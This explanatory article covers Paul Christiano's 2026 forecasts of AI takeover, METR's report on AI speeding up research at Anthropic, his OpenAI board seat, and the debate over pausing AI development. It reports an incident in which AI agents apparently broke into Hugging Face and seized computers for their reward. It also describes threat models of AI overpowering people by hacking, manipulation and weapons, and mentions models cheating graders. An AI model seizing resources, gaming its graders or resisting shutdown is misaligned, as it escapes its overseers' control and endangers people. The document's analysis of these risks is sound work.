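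Christiano also cited a test by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that uses jobs of the kind companies give freelancers, each taking about ten hours. AI had completed less than 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and now completed around 40%. This is a more direct sign of economic usefulness than a mathematical proof, although completing a well-defined job is different from deciding which research to do.

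He said progress could not continue at its current pace forever, but saw no evidence that it would slow within four years. He thought that if the next four years resembled the period since 2018, there could be billions of AI systems that were better than the best humans at everything, thought much faster and pursued their goals relentlessly.

He then described how such systems might overpower people by hacking computers, manipulating people and politics, controlling drones and robots, and designing new weapons. He did not think people could rely on shutting the systems down, partly because a person, company or country that stops using AI takes a risk if others continue.

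### What METR measured at Anthropic

Companies hold most of the evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research, which Christiano complained about in his second lecture. Anthropic had recently let outsiders see some of its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, describes an 11-week investigation inside the company. METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on computing, training methods, staff numbers and the test scores of unreleased models.

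They measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

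METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If Anthropic's pace doubled, for example, it would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports some results that complicate this picture. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the scores. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4 times. METR said this figure might be lower because earlier scores understated what Anthropic's models could do, or because Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than other companies do.

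METR also warned that the index uses tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive. But it might have underestimated the acceleration if automation was now increasing more quickly. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

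AI was still mostly helping Anthropic's researchers and made few fully independent contributions. METR saw signs that this would change soon. It found no shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would clearly stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of these limits had changed several times during the investigation, and it wasn't confident in the result.

Outsiders can't properly check any of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR acknowledged that the public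 had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

METR began as part of Christiano's organisation, so its support for his view is less independent than it may look. But its team had not expected to find much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also criticised Anthropic, finding that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

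The result also helps explain why Epoch's index had shown a fairly steady pace since 2024. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could reasonably argue that there was one jump and no lasting acceleration. Anthropic's unreleased models made the acceleration visible. If companies keep their best models private for longer, the public record will become a worse guide to how fast AI is advancing.

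Christiano thought the important point was that the pace seemed to have roughly doubled despite diminishing returns and limited computing power. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, thought in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, although she had not seen the unredacted report. Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra added that a simple extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Christiano had used similar arithmetic in 2021, but one measured doubling does not show that the next will take half as long.

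### Compared with 2023

| | 2023 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover, with realistic efforts to prevent it | 22%, with no deadline | "High risk" within three years; in September, 15% for catastrophic loss of control in that time |
| AI takeover with little or no precaution | About 50% for systems that humans build, without policy efforts | About a coin flip on the fastest and easiest path |
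| Loss of control within a year | No figure | 4% in September; nearer 10% than 1% in November |
| Very powerful AI | AI able to build a Dyson sphere: 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 | Superintelligence: about one in three within a year, without a slowdown |
| Death of most people | 20% within ten years of powerful AI | No figure, but "reasonably likely" that many would die during or soon after a takeover |

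Christiano's estimate of the risk in a world with few precautions was about 50% in both 2023 and 2026, but the conditions were not identical. In 2023 he assumed no policy effort but still allowed for companies that wanted a safe product. In 2026 he assumed that developers would build AI by the quickest and easiest route, which might leave out some of that ordinary caution.

The expected date moved much more. In 2023 he gave a 15% chance that AI capable of building a Dyson sphere would exist by 2030, a little over six years away. In 2026 he gave a one in three chance of superintelligence within one year. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because the ability to build a Dyson sphere would probably come later than superintelligence, and because the 15% allowed for deliberate slowdowns while the one in three assumed there would be none. His 2023 figure before that allowance was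 25%, but going from 25% by 2030 to one in three by late 2027 is still a large change.

His 15% is also more alarming than it looks beside the 22% of 2023, because it covers only three years, while the 22% covered every AI takeover that might ever happen. Christiano did not publish a new long-term estimate, so nobody can tell how much of the 15% was earlier risk that he now expected sooner and how much was new.

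He told Patel that the most obvious mistake in his past predictions was that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated". He added that this had already been true a year earlier, before the latest results. His lost bet on the Mathematical Olympiad is one example.

His new forecast also fits poorly with his old case for a slow takeoff, in which weaker AI would transform the economy for years before the most dangerous systems arrived. Superintelligence in 2027 would leave no time for that transformation.

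### Whether an incident would snowball

Mowshowitz took Christiano's warning seriously but thought that many people would not believe an incident like the one at Hugging Face could grow into a takeover. He described several better outcomes. A system might get its reward and have no further use for the computers it had seized. It might decide that seizing computers was too risky, or people might notice before the damage became permanent or too expensive to repair.

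In July, OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers about a week after the attack ended and moved to contain them. That shows people can recover from an incident on that scale, but a week's delay might be too long with systems that work much faster or hide their actions better.

Even if most incidents end in one of the milder ways, the danger may not be small. If one incident in a hundred grows beyond human control and companies have 50 independent incidents, the chance of at least one disaster is about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Nobody knows the real proportion, and companies may learn enough from the early incidents to prevent later ones. Christiano's forecast depends heavily on how well they learn, and he told Patel that developers' risk assessment was probably not mature enough to detect when things began to go wrong.

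Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, told Business Insider before the lectures that AI could worsen serious dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation. But he said he saw no credible near-term scenario in which humanity died out. Antena 3 contrasts his view with that of Evan Hubinger, who said in September that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. Hinton called a 10% estimate over that period not unreasonable.

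Marcus's objection applies only partly to Christiano, who was predicting a loss of control. Christiano thought many people might die as a result, but a takeover that left most people alive would still fit his prediction. Someone could agree with Marcus about extinction and still worry about AI systems seizing a company or a government. However, predictions of extinction and of takeover both assume that AI will soon be able to turn serious but limited harm into something people cannot reverse. Marcus questions that assumption, and no incident has yet demonstrated such an ability.

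### How far one month should change a forecast

Mowshowitz had a different worry about the reaction to METR's report and Christiano's predictions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he wrote that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, when it was only a possibility. He put the chance of AI that could fully automate AI research that year at somewhat under 50%. He also warned that when progress is accelerating, a small error in the rate can change the predicted date a lot.

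Christiano did not make the mistake Mowshowitz described, since his one-in-three estimate leaves a two-in-three chance that superintelligence does not arrive within a year even without a slowdown. But he had raised his estimate of sustained acceleration by about 17 percentage points in two months, partly because of an extraordinary month in one subject and partly because of a report whose best evidence the public could not see. Mowshowitz thought the new information should not have moved people so much, because companies had been saying similar things for months. He saw many of the changes as late corrections of earlier forecasts, which fits Christiano's remark that he had been wrong about the speed of AI a year before.

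Christiano told the Toronto audience that there was no quantitative model and no set of similar past events that would show whether the chance of takeover was 10% or 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor had used the same facts in 2024 to argue that governments should not base policy on such estimates. Christiano instead concluded that it had become urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow a government was three, six or 12 months away.

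## A seat on OpenAI's board and the case for slowing down, autumn 2026

Christiano gave these warnings while on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He had joined the board on 9 September 2026, more than five years after he left the company. In November he argued publicly that OpenAI and its rivals should stop improving their methods until they could protect their models from theft.

### What the seat allows him to do

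OpenAI has two boards, one for the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, and one for OpenAI Group PBC, the company that develops and sells the models. The Foundation controls the company and owns a significant share of it. This structure dates from a reorganisation in October 2025, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware had spent a year reviewing.

The OpenAI Foundation announced three roles for Christiano:

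- He is a member of the Foundation's board.
- He sits on that board's Safety and Security Committee, which "provides governance over safety and security practices across all of OpenAI", including the company.
- He is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

Axios reported that he was joining both boards, but he has no vote on the company's.

The committee's power is less clear. When OpenAI (2024) created it, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was a member. When the Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it used the broader word "governance" but did not say whether the committee can block a release. InternetUA, a Ukrainian site that carried TechCrunch's coverage, however, reported that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato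 sicurezza modelli*, an Italian report, also described it as the body that says yes or no.

If those reports are right, Christiano belongs to a group that can stop a release. But his November proposal concerns research inside the companies, which happens long before a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, is only an observer on the company's board, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*. Their influence on research therefore depends on how far the Foundation uses its control of the company.

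Christiano remained a senior technical adviser at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. He agreed to stay out of all its work on OpenAI and to stop helping with any of its model evaluations, which had been part of his job.

### Why he joined

In his September statement, Christiano wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he believed "if OpenAI rises to the occasion we could significantly reduce risk". He added that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular", and that people should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

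Without that request, people who trust Christiano might easily have concluded from his seat on the safety committee alone that OpenAI must be fairly safe. Outsiders can't check what a company's directors argue about in private, but they can check whether it publishes its test results, delays a model or admits independent evaluators.

Christiano thought developers had a lot of power to improve the situation on their own. They could strengthen their protections and slow development as necessary, publish evidence about the risks and how well the protections work, and help write shared safety standards. But he believed reducing the risk to an acceptable level would also require coordination within and between countries.

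When he left OpenAI in 2021, he thought it would help to have people who weren't seen as partisans of a lab. He has given up some of that independence. He still gives lectures and interviews in his own name, but when he met journalists in October he did not discuss decisions by OpenAI or particular governments, according to BetaKit. The public therefore hears his views on the industry but not on OpenAI's individual choices, which he can now judge better than most people.

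### Influence from within, or cover

The day before the announcement, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". TecnoAndroid contrasted the two men, who shared a worry but responded in opposite ways, Coxon by leaving a lab and Christiano by joining the board of one. It added that the appointment was useful to OpenAI as a signal to outsiders. Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026) called it a very political signal, and not a reassuring one, at a time when people were criticising OpenAI's safety procedures.

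Christiano's appointment did little to protect OpenAI from criticism in the first days. Raj (2026), in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, reported his statement mainly as a warning about the company he had just joined. Early coverage focused on that warning and on OpenAI's recent incidents, and contained little detailed argument against his taking the seat.

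Christiano described the main objection in 2021, when he said his work might have given "social cover" to irresponsible projects. A board seat could do this more effectively than research, because a company can point to it whenever someone questions its safety. In his first two months on the board, Christiano told large audiences that AI companies should slow down, which counts against this objection. But if OpenAI overruled or ignored the committee, outsiders might learn of it only if a member spoke up or resigned. According to InternetUA, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents when Christiano joined.

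A reader who replied to Christiano's statement suggested a middle course between trusting a lab and demanding a pause. OpenAI would keep its authority to develop AI only under explicit conditions for stopping and restarting. It would also have to give independent people access to the evidence, protect staff who dissent and disclose incidents. The reader asked how much of this the committee could realistically carry out. Most of these measures would also give the public something to check.

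### Slow down now, and secure the models first

Christiano's third Hinton lecture, on 11 November, was about what people should do. 80,000 Hours lists its subjects as transparency, shared safety standards, international coordination and what slowing down would involve. According to the 80,000 Hours summary, he thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security, governance and risk management to stop later, when stopping matters most.

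In the November interview with Patel, he proposed more specifically that AI companies pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their model weights and research secrets. Algorithmic progress means better designs and training methods, rather than more computing power. People could keep using the AI they already have, a point Rodriguez (2026) makes about slowdowns in general in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*.

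Christiano focused on algorithms because better methods would drive the intelligence explosion he feared. A rule that only restricted releases could take effect too late. He told Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre might be so capable that people would have very little chance of controlling it.

He argues for putting security first by imagining a company that does the right thing. Halfway through an intelligence explosion, it notices that its models are becoming dangerous and holds back the newest one. It has an extremely powerful system that it doesn't trust, and its security is too weak to keep out a determined state. If China steals the weights or the methods, a rival that may be less careful will have caught up. The company can then no longer stop without risking falling behind, even if it sees its own models going wrong.

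A company that wants to be able to stop later must become secure before it builds the model it might have to hold back. This is why Christiano wants a slowdown now, even though he thinks much of the danger is further off.

Good enough security may be very hard to achieve. In his account of the interview, Mowshowitz writes that it seems impossible to protect a model from a state if it runs on the major cloud services, across a large share of the world's AI chips. A model that stays inside the company has at least some chance of staying secure, but this is also the least profitable arrangement, because AI companies make their money by serving models to as many customers as possible.

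Karnofsky saw the difficulty of securing models against states as a reason for Anthropic not to promise such security on its own. Christiano's answer to much the same problem was that the companies should pause. If Karnofsky is right that the security work could take years, the pause could last years too, far longer than any of OpenAI's pauses in 2026.

Christiano also wanted time for alignment. According to Patel's summary, Christiano expected that fixing the flaws that let models cheat and building better systems to grade their work would help for the next few generations of models. But he didn't think any single current approach had more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion.

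That plan depends on people being able to pause partway through and check what the AI systems have proposed. In October, Christiano told BetaKit and other journalists that large parts of AI development would soon be "extremely hard" for humans to follow, so people would have to rely on AI to review other AI. In 2022 he had answered Yudkowsky by arguing that checking research is much easier than producing it. In 2026 he still relied on that claim, but he was less sure that people could do the checking themselves.

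### What has changed since 2023

Under the pause Christiano proposed in 2026, as under a responsible scaling policy, companies would stop until their protections were adequate and could then continue. In 2023 he already wanted security to be among a company's first protections, and he still thinks companies can't reduce the risk enough by acting alone.

Between 2023 and 2026, Christiano changed his judgement of how close the danger was. In 2023 he thought a company with a good enough plan could defend continuing development. He was ambivalent about a pause in the West alone, and expected a year's pause to be worth more later. In 2026 he asked the leading companies to pause without waiting for a global agreement. This is consistent with his earlier view that a later pause is worth more, because stopping now is meant to make the later pause possible.

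He has also said less about chips. His own overhang objection applies to a pause that covers only algorithms, because factories would keep making chips. The objection matters less if the pause is meant to give companies time to finish a specific task, such as securing their model weights. A company that has done so stays better protected even if its research later makes up the lost time.

It is harder to tell what Christiano now thinks of the companies' own responsible scaling policies, because his September statement did not mention them. In 2023 he had put much of his hope in each company publishing its own conditions for stopping, but in the statement he asked for shared standards and for evidence that outsiders can verify. He did not say there that Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause or the Hugging Face break-in had made him trust such policies less, though both would be good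 reasons to. He attributed his greater concern to the recent growth in AI's abilities and the continued difficulty of alignment.

Readers therefore have to infer how much of his 2023 case he has abandoned. He may think that it was right and that the time to stop has come, or he may agree with his critics that companies can't be trusted to apply their own conditions. His statements about the risk support the first reading, but his insistence on external verification also fits the second.

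### Amodei's two essays

Three days after Christiano's statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing that AI was advancing too quickly and that the companies building it were not fully in control. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, summarises Amodei's plan in three stages. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, then labs in the United States and other democracies would coordinate, and eventually there would be some international coordination including China. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would too.

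This has much in common with what Christiano wants. Both men think that development is moving too fast, that outsiders should be able to examine the companies and that coordination should extend beyond one country. But if an evaluator sees everything and can publish little, the public has to trust the evaluator because it can't verify the results. Mowshowitz also complained that the labs had not given evaluators the full "employee-like access" they had promised, in order to protect their intellectual property.

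In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed principles for a federal law, including independently audited risk reports, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. He wanted the law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and argued that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes. He also supported three bills meant to restrain China's AI development.

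Amodei and Christiano disagree about a pause, however. Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that he believed people could build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build AI safely. Christiano does not think the alignment needed to build superintelligence safely exists yet.

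Mowshowitz found no explanation in the essay of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or of how he would notice if it couldn't. He wanted Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. The answer would show whether Amodei objects to pausing at all or only to pausing while others continue.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, criticised Amodei for implying that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He thinks that reducing the risk that much would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed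 and China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. His pause depends much more on diplomacy than Christiano's, which depends on security work that companies can start themselves.

### Whether China would gain

President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. This is the usual political objection to any slowdown, that Chinese companies would get time to catch up if American companies stopped.

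Christiano's answer is that a lead is worth little if China can steal it. Suppose an American company is 12 months ahead and needs a six-month pause to become secure. If its Chinese rival keeps advancing at the same pace, the company comes out of the pause six months ahead. If it races on with weak security, it keeps its 12 months unless someone steals its best model, in which case it has no lead at all. Let *q* be the chance of theft. The average lead from racing is then

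12 × (1 − *q*) months,

which is less than six months if *q* is above one half. So, if only the average lead matters, the pause is worthwhile when theft is more likely than not.

But Christiano cares about security as well as the average lead. A secure company that is six months ahead can use those months to stop when its models become dangerous, while a company with a 12-month lead and poor security might never be able to. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, also writes that weak security makes it harder for a company to slow down, even after it has discovered that its systems are uncontrollable.

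The example also shows that the answer fails if becoming secure takes longer than the lead lasts, because the company then loses its whole lead during the pause. Karnofsky's estimate makes that a real possibility. The answer is also weaker if a company can improve its security while it continues its research. Christiano has a strong argument against racing without security, but a pause is necessary only if companies can't or won't do both at once.

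Mowshowitz thinks people worry far too much about rivals catching up through ordinary research, even during a substantial pause by the top American labs. He thinks theft could be a much bigger problem. Amodei is also less worried about China than his rejection of a pause suggests. In his second essay he argued that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

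### Getting companies and governments to do it

Companies still have a strong reason not to be the first to slow down. Rodriguez points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release something better and win customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company will sometimes accept this disadvantage for a few weeks, but Christiano's condition could require it to do so for much longer.

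Others preferred "pacing" to pausing. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that stopping and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder, and that it is better to choose how fast AI advances, slowing down when security or institutions can't keep up. But he says nobody knows how to do this. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Nathan Lambert also preferred pacing, although he argued that nobody can measure the frontier. Christiano's condition is somewhat easier to test, because experts can try to steal a model. They can show that its security is bad, but it is much harder to show that no state could get in.

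Patel (2026) headed a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, with the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil put the chance at around 20%. They agreed that even a 20% chance justified a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it expects to need a global treaty.

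Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the US government on AI risk, think a treaty is unachievable. On Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris called it a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expected Trump and Xi to negotiate directly, but only after an AI accident had killed people, perhaps by cutting off power to tens of millions for a month. Even then, he said, the United States would have to verify that China had stopped, and the technology to do so with confidence does not yet exist.
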